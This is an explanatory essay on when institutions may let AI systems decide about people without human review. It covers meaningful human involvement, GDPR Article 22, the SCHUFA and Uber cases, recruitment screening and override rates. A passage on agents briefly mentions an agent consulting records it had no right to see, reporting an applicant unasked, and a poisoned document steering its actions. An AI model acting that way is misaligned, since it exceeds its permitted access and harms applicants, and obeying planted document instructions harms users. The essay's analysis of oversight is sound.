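# When an institution may let an AI system decide without human judgment: the review criteria and how they are set

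## What it means to take human judgment out of a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to settle a question about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, how much benefit she receives, or whether an employer reads her application. Organisations have long used software for parts of this work and had an official sign off on the result. Some AI systems now renew prescriptions, reject job applicants, set benefit amounts and drive cars without a person judging the case first. The conditions under which an institution may work this way depend a good deal on what the official was there to do.

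Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan, and her credit file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank refuses her. It could have made that decision in four ways.

### Four ways to refuse a loan

A loan officer who sees a debt in an applicant's file can ask her about it on his own. If she tells him the debt is not hers, he may check, or he may not believe her, but her objection has reached someone who can act on it before the bank decides.

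Software can process the file first and give the officer a score and a recommendation to refuse, which he considers before deciding. European data protection authorities used this case in draft guidance on profiling. Their example, which the campaign group Privacy International (2017) quoted in its response, describes a human who uses a profile to decide whether to agree the loan.

The system can also send out refusals itself while an employee monitors its decisions on a screen and can stop any of them within, say, an hour. If the employee is busy with other cases for that hour, the refusal stands.

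If the system decides alone, it can refuse a loan in seconds because of a debt wrongly listed on the applicant's credit file, and no one at the bank hears about the error until she complains. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave "an online decision to award a loan" as an example of an automated decision in its earlier guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the applicant could have told a loan officer about the error, but an automated process may give her no equivalent opportunity.

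The second way, which is what *human in the loop* usually means, requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. In the third, *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Writers use both phrases loosely. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) says there is no clear-cut definition, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use *human in the loop* to mean any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision.

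*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether a decision would still be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, the person is on the loop. By this test, a duty to approve differs in kind from a one-hour right of veto, although an older scale of automation levels lists them as neighbouring steps. A loan cannot go ahead until the officer who must approve it acts, whereas a refusal takes effect if the supervisor who could veto it does nothing. The test applies to each process separately. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A bank could likewise require approval for large loans and only monitor small ones, so its claim to have a human in the loop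 means little unless it specifies which decisions the claim covers.

A *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement, whatever the organisation calls it. Meaningful involvement means review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This category covers more than the fourth way of refusing the loan. An officer who clicks "approve" on several hundred recommendations a morning without reading them is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the refusals are still solely automated. The supervised system's decisions may also be solely automated. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decisions under the UK's general data protection law, the ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement, because the unchecked cases have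 had no human involvement. Whether a review is meaningful is a legal question, and regulators have their own tests for it.

### Permission to decide without review

*Institutional acceptance* is a formal decision by an authorized body that a system may, on stated conditions, decide without prior human review.

An AI system's technical ability to make a decision does not give an institution permission to let it decide. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022), which makes a general case for automation in US agencies, cites research suggesting that algorithms for bail decisions could cut jailing rates by up to 42 percent with no change in crime. Even if that estimate is right, a court would still need permission to let an algorithm set bail. Coglianese and Lai do not treat good performance as sufficient either. They want an agency to check preconditions first, such as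 adequate data and a precisely stated goal, then compare the system with the existing human process, and then build a justification that will satisfy legislators, courts and the public.

Public approval of an automated system is also separate from permission to use it. According to Coglianese and Lai, customers who have had a dispute on eBay, which settles disputes with fully automated software, are more likely to return than customers who never had one. That is good evidence about eBay's service, but it doesn't authorise a public tribunal to copy it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in it. People might resent such a system even if a competent body had properly authorised it.

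An institution can also let software make decisions without having decided to allow it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, from the legal publisher Chambers, reports that the employers did not realize they were doing so. A tentative conclusion drawn from 30 employers does not establish how common this is. But an employer who does not know that its software is rejecting applicants without human review cannot have decided that it may.

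### The jobs of a human reviewer

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker might want the human in the loop to fill, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which ones they have in mind. Without knowing the intended roles, nobody can judge whether removing the human does any harm. Anyone who proposes removing the human therefore has to show, for each role, that something else will fill it or that nobody needs it filled.

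The most obvious job of human judgment is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When people did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were still wrong, which is a very high rate for a process with a safeguard. The gap does not measure the reviewers' skill, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Finding out how well reviewers catch errors in general would take a proper comparison. Errors still need to be caught, but the bank might do this in another way for the loan applicant,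 by showing her the file and giving her ten days to dispute it before any refusal takes effect.

A decision can be absurd even when every entry behind it is accurate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The assessor recorded no foot problems for one person, because that person was an amputee. A human filled in the form, but nobody had the power to consider anything beyond it when the decision was made. Crootof and colleagues give a medical case in which a system estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness adjusts the estimate. The obvious substitute for this kind of judgment is *escalation*, in which the system hands a case to a person under set rules, but somebody has to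 write those rules in advance, and these cases are a problem because nobody foresaw them.

*Discretion* is the room the law leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful outcomes in an individual case. The loan officer uses it when an applicant earns slightly less than the bank likes to see but starts a better job next month. He may lend or refuse without breaking a rule. Crootof and colleagues note that judges use it when they depart from sentencing guidelines that leave out some mitigating factors. An institution can most plausibly argue that this function of human judgment is unnecessary, because discretion also allows two identical applicants to get different answers depending on who decides. Some institutions would be glad to lose it, but they have to argue openly for removing it, since the legislature may have granted it on purpose.

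The officer can also tell the applicant why she was refused, which helps the applicant decide whether to accept the refusal or how best to contest it. Coglianese and Lai rightly point out that human decision-making can be a black box too, and that nobody expects complete explanations from officials. But the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, argues that conventional systems demand reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. If so, human opacity cannot excuse a machine from giving reasons. A proposal should state what reasons the applicant will get, and whether they are the ones that actually produced the refusal. Crootof and colleagues are rightly wary of a human who supplies a rationalisation afterwards.

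Finally, someone has to be responsible for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without these may be a "liability sponge", a phrase they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. A liability sponge takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect, and may shield the people who designed or bought the system. The applicant loses nothing if the institution removes that reviewer, as long as it names who will answer for the decision instead.

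The remaining roles on the list are taking over when the system breaks down, slowing a process that runs too fast, protecting the applicant's dignity, and keeping a human reviewer employed. A proposal can probably set aside the reviewer's job, since keeping it does little for the applicant. It cannot set aside the applicant's dignity, and greater accuracy may do nothing to protect it.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

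Showing that something else does these jobs is harder for some kinds of system than for others. For example, one criterion might be that the system should refuse only applicants the bank would refuse under its own lending policy.

With *fixed rules*, a programmer writes the policy into software by hand, such as refusing anyone under 18 or anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of income. This involves no AI, but ICO notes in *What is ADM?* (2026) that a decision can count as automated without it. ICO treats the simplest rules as the human's own decision, as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards its till will accept. An examiner can compare the code with the policy and test cases on either side of each threshold. Programmers can still make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy with their own judgments, and over twenty years British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters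 of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software. But an examiner can in principle trace each refusal to a line of code that someone wrote.

A *learned predictive model* gets its weights from past cases. It may imitate the decisions of earlier loan officers, or it may predict an outcome such as repayment. Either way, no line in the policy exists to check the model against. A model that imitates people can match their decisions for bad reasons, as when an essay grader gives higher scores for sophisticated vocabulary whether or not the essay makes sense. When a model predicts an outcome, it may be accurate but predict the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health algorithm whose developers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra help.

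So the examiner needs outcome data from people like those who will apply, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The data also become outdated. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic forecasting model that works in stable times but fails in a pandemic recession. Predictive profiling always has a margin of error, as the ICO observes, so the criterion has to become an acceptable rate of wrong refusals, which somebody must set.

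An *agent* built on a language model (a program trained to produce text) has a goal and a set of tools, and works out for itself which steps to take. It might read the application, search for records, write to the employer, reach a decision and send the letter. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The separation matters for the loan because every refusal could be correct under the policy even if the agent had consulted a record it had no right to see, or had reported the applicant to a credit agency unasked. The examiner therefore has to check the steps the agent took as well as its decision. Darapaneni and colleagues also describe failures that spread from one part of such a system to another, as when a poisoned document leads the agent to take an action.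 This is a risk in lending because applicants supply many of the documents.

Supervision also gets harder. Baum and Laux suggest that because of agents' speed, opacity and scale, correcting them in real time or afterward may not be enough, but limits that people set beforehand on what agents may do could still work. They leave the full argument to later research, so this is a reasonable conjecture for now.

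### The questions to ask of a proposal

No general standard tells an institution when it may accept solely automated decisions. The criteria are spread across data protection law, administrative law, product approval, weapons policy and experimental permits. Scholars have not supplied a general standard either, and some doubt that anyone could. Crootof and colleagues see "no one-size-fits-all regulation", and Coglianese and Lai hold that the judgment makes sense only for a specific task in a specific context. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems, lists as open questions when a human should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them and how to resolve disagreements. UK law permits solely automated decisions, subject to restrictions and safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated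 if it involves no meaningful human involvement. But the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently.

The official or committee that must rule on a proposal can start with the questions that could end the review, because there is little point in a costly trial of a system that the law forbids.

1. Does a person still make the decision, or has human involvement already become a formality?
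2. Does the law allow this decision to be automated at all?
3. Are there reasons to keep a human decision-maker that no gain in accuracy would answer?
4. How does the system compare with the human review that it would replace?
5. Can the institution remove human review in stages, and how many cases at each stage would prove anything?
6. What do the existing approval regimes for medical devices, vehicles, weapons and AI agents require before a system may act alone?
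7. Once no one reviews first, who hears the appeal, who pays for the harm, and who can withdraw the permission?
8. Who has the standing to set these criteria, and by what procedure?

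## Establishing whether a person still makes the decision

An institution that believes its staff still make the decisions will not ask for permission to let an AI system make them. Nobody then tests the system, sets conditions on its use or decides who is responsible for its mistakes. The examiner of a proposal must therefore first find out what the staff actually do with each case.

An institution can mistakenly believe in good faith that a person still makes the decision. Suppose a bank buys a credit score to help its loan officers. The officers find that the score is usually right, and the bank gives them more cases. Two years later they confirm refusals without opening the files, although nobody at the bank chose to remove human judgment. Other organisations have a motive to ignore such a change, because having a person sign off on each case may keep the process outside the rules on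 automated decisions.

Complaints are a poor way to find out whether a person still makes the decision. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), in the trade publication PPC Land, reports a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could insist on a person stepping in when a system decides about them. Even a loan applicant who knows her rights cannot see whether anyone at the bank opened her file.

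### From "solely" to "meaningful"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Regulators rejected early on a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any process in which a person played some part, even an officer who clicks through several hundred recommendations a morning. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), published on the legal blog Data Protection Report, reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had both advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

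"Routinely" is an awkward word for this, because an officer who checks every case will still routinely agree with a good system. The regulators presumably object to agreement without checking, which is much harder to detect from outside.

The UK Parliament has since written the regulators' reading into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay. Heavy reliance on a credit score is therefore a reason to doubt that the officer decided, though the Act does not set a level of reliance that settles the question.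 Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying kinds of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The officer who approves refusals unread has had that opportunity, and so, arguably, has a supervisor with a one-hour veto. A token reviewer would therefore pass this test, which Parliament evidently could have written for banks and employers but did not.

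The ICO's practical test, set out in *Meaningful human involvement*, is whether a human can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was still a draft in June 2026, after the consultation closed on 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final text later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice. An examiner can rely on the wording of Article 22A now, but the ICO may still change its advice on how to apply it.

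The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making set three conditions for human involvement, and a reviewer must meet all of them. She must know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. This test is the easiest to turn into a checklist. For example, a loan officer who sees only a score and a recommendation fails the second condition if the file contains other relevant information, even if she is senior and understands the score well.

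The draft on meaningful human intervention that the Dutch regulator opened for consultation in March 2025 also stresses the assessor's authority. According to PPC Land's summary, assessors must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when a case warrants it. An officer who has full formal authority but has never reversed an obviously wrong refusal would not meet this requirement.

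Colorado's law is broader, covering systems whose output "materially influences" a decision about a person. On the ordinary meaning of those words, the law can cover a system even when an officer studies every file and makes every decision herself, provided the system's score materially influences her. An examiner who wants to know whether a person still exercises judgment therefore needs one of the narrower tests.

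The differences show up when the tests are applied to two loan officers.

| Test | She approves refusals unread | She studies the score and the file, and can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" in the GDPR, as regulators read it | Automated | Not automated |
| UK Article 22A | Automated | Not automated |
| UK intelligence services | Not automated | Not automated |
| California's three conditions | Automated | Not automated, if she knows how to interpret the score |
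| Colorado's "materially influences" | Covered | Covered, if the score materially influences her |

### When the score is already the decision

Most of these tests check for a person at the point of decision, so the examiner has to know where that point is. It can come earlier than the institution thinks. A German bank refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The law firm TLT recounts in *SCHUFA case* that she asked SCHUFA to erase her data, and the dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA had only calculated a probability and passed it on, and the bank had refused the loan.

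The Court nevertheless ruled against that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to a Cambridge University Press case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Court held that the automated calculation of the score is itself an automated individual decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, sets out the Court's two main reasons. First, the Wiesbaden court had described a practice in which an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, so little remained for the bank to decide. Second, not applying Article 22 would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score counted only as preparation for a bank employee's formal decision, an applicant could lose that entitlement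 even though the score had in effect settled her case.

The judgment sets no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. The referring court used "almost all" to describe how banks behaved, and the Verfassungsblog commentary observes that this factual finding made the score a decision. A score that officers actually weigh against other evidence could therefore fall outside the ruling. The finding also covered only low scores. A bank might examine good scores carefully and refuse every bad one automatically, so the examiner should look at refusals separately from approvals.

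The ICO's draft guidance similarly warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. One of its examples is a hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor may eventually see every patient, but if nobody meaningfully reviews the sorting, the order in which they wait is an automated decision. In another example, an insurer infers from drivers' social media posts whether they are safe and bases the premium on the result. The premium is still an automated decision even if an employee later discusses the policy with the customer.

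### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over decisions of this kind. A French human rights group had taken complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL, and the case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, which stopped those drivers from earning anything through Uber. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently.

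The CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority throughout, summarised the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The deactivations were automated individual decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", and they significantly affected drivers, who could no longer take rides. Because the authority found that no one had reviewed the deactivations, it did not need to judge whether a review was adequate. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

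Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also described the fraud suspensions as usually brief and denied permanently deactivating those accounts without human review. Uber and the regulator disagree about the facts of permanent deactivations for low ratings.

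The temporary suspensions raise a different issue because they can take effect before an employee reviews them. Suppose the software suspends a driver on Monday for taking a detour that looked like an attempt to inflate the fare, and an employee clears him on Thursday. The employee may have made a good decision about permanent removal, but nobody decided whether the driver should work on Tuesday. The Dutch authority treated temporary suspensions as decisions in their own right. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, thought such decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". That seems right for someone who depends on the income, although a ten-minute suspension would be a harder case.

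Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only that year and that reason, so it leaves out the fraud suspensions. It is more relevant to the size of the penalty than to whether a person made the decisions. According to PPC Land, the regulator has not published its own count of the drivers affected.

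The European Data Protection Board confirmed in October 2026, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had given a final ruling. A court may still overturn the regulator's decision. The complaint dates from 2020, so the authorities took about six years to establish that no person had been deciding, even though there were 171 complainants and an organisation supported them.

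### One recruiter and 2,000 applications

Many organisations are in a less clear-cut position than Uber because they employ people to look at some of the cases. The ICO's recruitment review, *Recruitment rewired*, which drew on more than 30 employers, found many such employers. The law firm Blake Morgan notes in *When the computer says no* that they had thought the rules did not apply to them because AI was only supporting human decisions. In practice, people did very little, particularly in shortlisting. The ICO concluded that such employers need more safeguards than the evidence suggests they have.

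The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest, in which case the problem is worse among other employers. But the ICO also set out to scrutinise major employers, which have the most applications to process and the strongest reason to automate. In *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), another law firm, DLA Piper, reads the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

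The ICO also explains in *Key findings* why employers get into this position. To stay outside the rules, they would need meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate at every stage, which conflicted with the efficiency they wanted from the tools. The conflict was most noticeable when they rejected people. A screening tool saves time mostly by letting recruiters skip the applications it ranks low.

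A recruiter might have 40 hours to review 2,000 applications that software has already ranked, or 72 seconds for each. She opens only the top 100, spends 24 minutes on each and invites 20 people to interview. Her employer tells applicants that a person makes every hiring decision. This is true for the 20 she invites and the 80 she turns down after reading their applications. The system alone rejects the other 1,900, or 95 percent of applicants. The cut-off falls at 100 because she has time to read only that many properly, and nobody has judged the person ranked 101st unsuitable.

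Summary figures can hide all of this. If the employer reports 40 hours of human review for 2,000 applications, a reader would assume each got a little over a minute, when 1,900 got none. The recruiter can also look very independent of the system. If a place in the top 100 counts as a recommendation to interview, she overruled 80 of the system's 100 recommendations. But she reversed none of its 1,900 rejections, because she never saw them. The examiner has to ask for separate figures for each outcome, and those for rejections matter most.

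The employer could try to put a person back into these decisions by telling the recruiter to spend 72 seconds on every application, which may be enough to spot a missing licence but is hardly enough to weigh an unusual career. If a proper reading takes six minutes, 2,000 applications need 200 hours, or five weeks of her time. She could instead read a random 100 of the low-ranked applications. This would be a worthwhile test of the ranking, but the ICO's draft does not count spot checks as involvement in the cases nobody checked. Reading only the borderline applications would also leave the rest unchecked, and the ICO expects employers to apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. Having a manager approve the list would not help either, because according to Blake Morgan a manager who merely shortlists the highest scores is not meaningfully involved.

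The employer can hire more recruiters, attract fewer applicants, or admit that the first stage is solely automated and seek permission to run it that way. The last option is respectable, and the ICO found that the public was generally comfortable with automated CV filtering. An employer that chooses it has to examine the ranking, which it had no reason to do while it believed the recruiter was deciding.

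### Signs an examiner can measure

The simplest evidence an examiner can collect about what a reviewer did is the time spent on each case. Most case-handling software can record when an officer opened and closed a case. If a loan file takes five minutes to read and the officer closed half of her cases within ten seconds, she did not read those files. The examiner should look at the whole spread of times, since an average would have hidden the recruiter's 1,900 unopened applications. Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because the officer may have left a file open while doing something else.

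The examiner can check the officer's access to the file nearly as easily, by sitting at the officer's desk and seeing what the screen shows before the officer decides. An officer who sees only a score of 540 and the word "refuse" cannot discover that an unpaid debt belongs to another customer with the same name. If the wrong entry looks genuine, she may not discover this from the full file either, so it also matters whether she can ask the applicant.

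Whether the officer can depart from the system's output is harder to verify. The software may let her change a refusal, but her manager may require a written justification for each change and none for agreeing, or her bonus may depend on closing 60 cases an hour. The examiner should ask for cases in which officers overruled the system, and find out what happened to the decision and to the officer. If the bank cannot produce any, either officers never had reason to overrule the system or they cannot do so in practice.

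That leaves the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the system's proposed outcome. It is the figure an institution is most likely to have at hand, and on its own a low one proves nothing. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong recommendations that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly reverses. The override rate *o* is then

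*o* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An officer's override rate, the share of the system's decisions that she reverses, does not show how carefully she reviews them. Suppose one bank's system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and a careful officer corrects both and makes no mistakes of her own. At another bank the system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and an inattentive officer corrects only two. Both officers have an override rate of 2 percent, but at the second bank 18 applicants in every 100 get a wrong decision. An officer who reversed 2 percent of cases at random, without reading them, would also have the same rate.

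For the same reason, a 98 percent acceptance rate is not the same as a 98 percent *agreement rate*, which is the share of cases in which a human reviewer would have decided as the system did. An officer who saw the recommendation first may have accepted it without deciding anything. The SCHUFA finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" is similarly ambiguous, since the banks could have checked every file or none. It could still support the Court's conclusion, because the Court was concerned with how strongly the banks drew on the score, not with how diligent their staff were.

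The override rate becomes useful once the examiner has independent information about errors. If an audit of the second bank's files shows that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, and officers overrode only 2 percent of all recommendations, they corrected at most one in ten of the wrong ones, even if every override was justified.

The examiner can also measure *d* directly by planting test cases. The bank could mix 50 fictitious applications into an officer's normal queue, each with an error that a reader of the file should notice, such as a debt with the wrong date of birth attached. The officer must not know which applications are fictitious, and the errors should resemble those the system really makes. If the officer catches 45, that is good evidence that she reads the files and is willing to act on what she finds. If she catches five, the bank has little basis for claiming that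 she makes the decisions, and the examiner should treat the bank's refusals as solely automated.

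## Checking whether the law allows the decision to be automated

If nobody at an institution makes a decision, the examiner next has to check whether the law lets a system make it. Legislators have chosen very different criteria, so the same proposal can meet one and fail another. Some require a legal basis for the automation itself, and others rule out automating decisions that involve discretion. Others consider how much harm a decision can do, or whether it is in favor of or against the person affected.

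Suppose a 52-year-old warehouse worker with multiple sclerosis applies to a national benefits agency for a disability benefit of 900 euros a month. She qualifies if she is under 65, has paid contributions for at least five years, and has a condition that substantially limits her ability to work. The agency proposes to have an AI system read her form and her neurologist's report, then grant or refuse the benefit without an official reviewing the case first.

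### Prohibition with exceptions: the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a right not to be subject to such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice read the article as a prohibition, which binds the agency whether or not she invokes it. Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

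The agency cannot use the contract exception, because a statutory benefit is not a contract. It probably cannot rely on consent either. According to the GDPR's preamble, people are unlikely to consent freely where a public authority has much more power than they do, and a woman who needs the money for rent cannot easily hold out for a human decision-maker. The remaining exception is authorisation by law. Because the neurologist's report is health data, Article 22(4) also requires either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases. In practice the agency needs a statute, and evidence of accuracy cannot replace one. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but complying with that duty does not provide the missing legal basis.

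A bank that wants to automate loan decisions would rely on the contract exception and argue that automation is "necessary". On a strict reading, automation is convenient rather than necessary, because banks long managed with loan officers. European data protection authorities leaned towards that reading in their 2018 guidance, under which automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But they accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might have no practical alternative to automated shortlisting.

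In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would also rewrite Article 22 to list the conditions under which an organisation may automate a decision, instead of giving the person a right. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply even where a person could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to this change. It expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

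That is a campaign group's forecast, and nobody can test it yet. Its policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), makes a better argument in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. She argues that if necessity depends on how a business has designed its service, automation can become lawful simply because the business model relies on it. For example, a bank that closes its branches and dismisses its loan officers creates its own need for automated decisions.

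The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of the Commission's idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. In April the Council's presidency circulated a second compromise. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the text as preserving a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the looser test of necessity remained in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.

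Under the June draft from the Council of the EU (2026), the fact that a human could also take a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. It therefore compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a loan officer. This text is in a recital, which does not bind anyone by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, and banks would certainly cite this one.

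The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position. The newspaper's summary covers cookies, research and the definition of personal data but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft remains the best guide to what governments want on that article. In mid-November the changes were still a proposal, so the examiner should apply Article 22 as it stands.

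The dispute over the wording is about contracts, so its outcome hardly matters for the disability benefit. It would matter more if the warehouse worker had a private disability policy, although her insurer would still have to satisfy the condition on health data.

Another part of the package could affect her more. EDRi objects that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for requests for access to personal data by claiming they are abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. The article covers a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. A person who cannot find out how an organisation used her data will have trouble showing that it broke Article 22.

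### Permission with safeguards: the UK

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has by default allowed organisations to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, without having to fit them into one of the old exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A bank in Leeds can therefore automate its loan refusals without having to argue that automation is necessary, which a bank in Frankfurt must still do.

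The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. Article 22B of the UK GDPR forbids solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. Under the second, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and in either case a substantial public interest must justify using the sensitive data.

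The warehouse worker's application therefore falls outside the general permission, so a British agency, much like an agency elsewhere in Europe, needs a law that authorizes the automated decision. The British agency may find one more easily, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament passed that section long before anyone proposed using software to weigh a neurologist's report, and a court might ask whether Parliament intended to allow this. But the wording does cover it, so the agency would still have to establish the substantial public interest and provide the safeguards.

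The type of data is only a rough guide to what is at stake. A council that decides on disabled parking permits uses health data and must meet the stricter rule, while a mortgage lender whose refusal means a family loses its house might use only financial data and fall under the permissive rule. The particular risk of discrimination from sensitive data is a good reason for the extra condition, but the examiner should not assume that a decision is minor because it uses no sensitive data.

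### Decisions without discretion: Germany, Finland and France

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. In German law, discretion is the choice of what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether they are met. Examiners have this leeway when they grade a state examination, and courts review their judgment only within limits.

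"Discretion" and "margin of assessment" are both narrower terms than they sound. Germany pays a full pension for reduced earning capacity to people who cannot work at least three hours a day under normal labour market conditions. To decide whether a woman with multiple sclerosis can work three hours, an official must weigh medical evidence, and two careful officials might disagree. But a court can review the answer in full, so on the usual analysis the official has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A criterion that seems to reserve difficult judgments for people would therefore allow this one to be automated.

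German law avoids that result for social benefits because section 35a does not govern them. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows full automation only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts the claimant has reported that the automated process would miss. If she writes that she can stand for an hour in the morning but not after lunch, the agency cannot ignore this just because the form has no field for it. An official should surely read a disputed medical report, although the agency itself is the first to judge whether a case needs an official.

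Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if no part of it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow rules that people drew up in advance based on the law, so the authority cannot leave it to a model trained on past awards.

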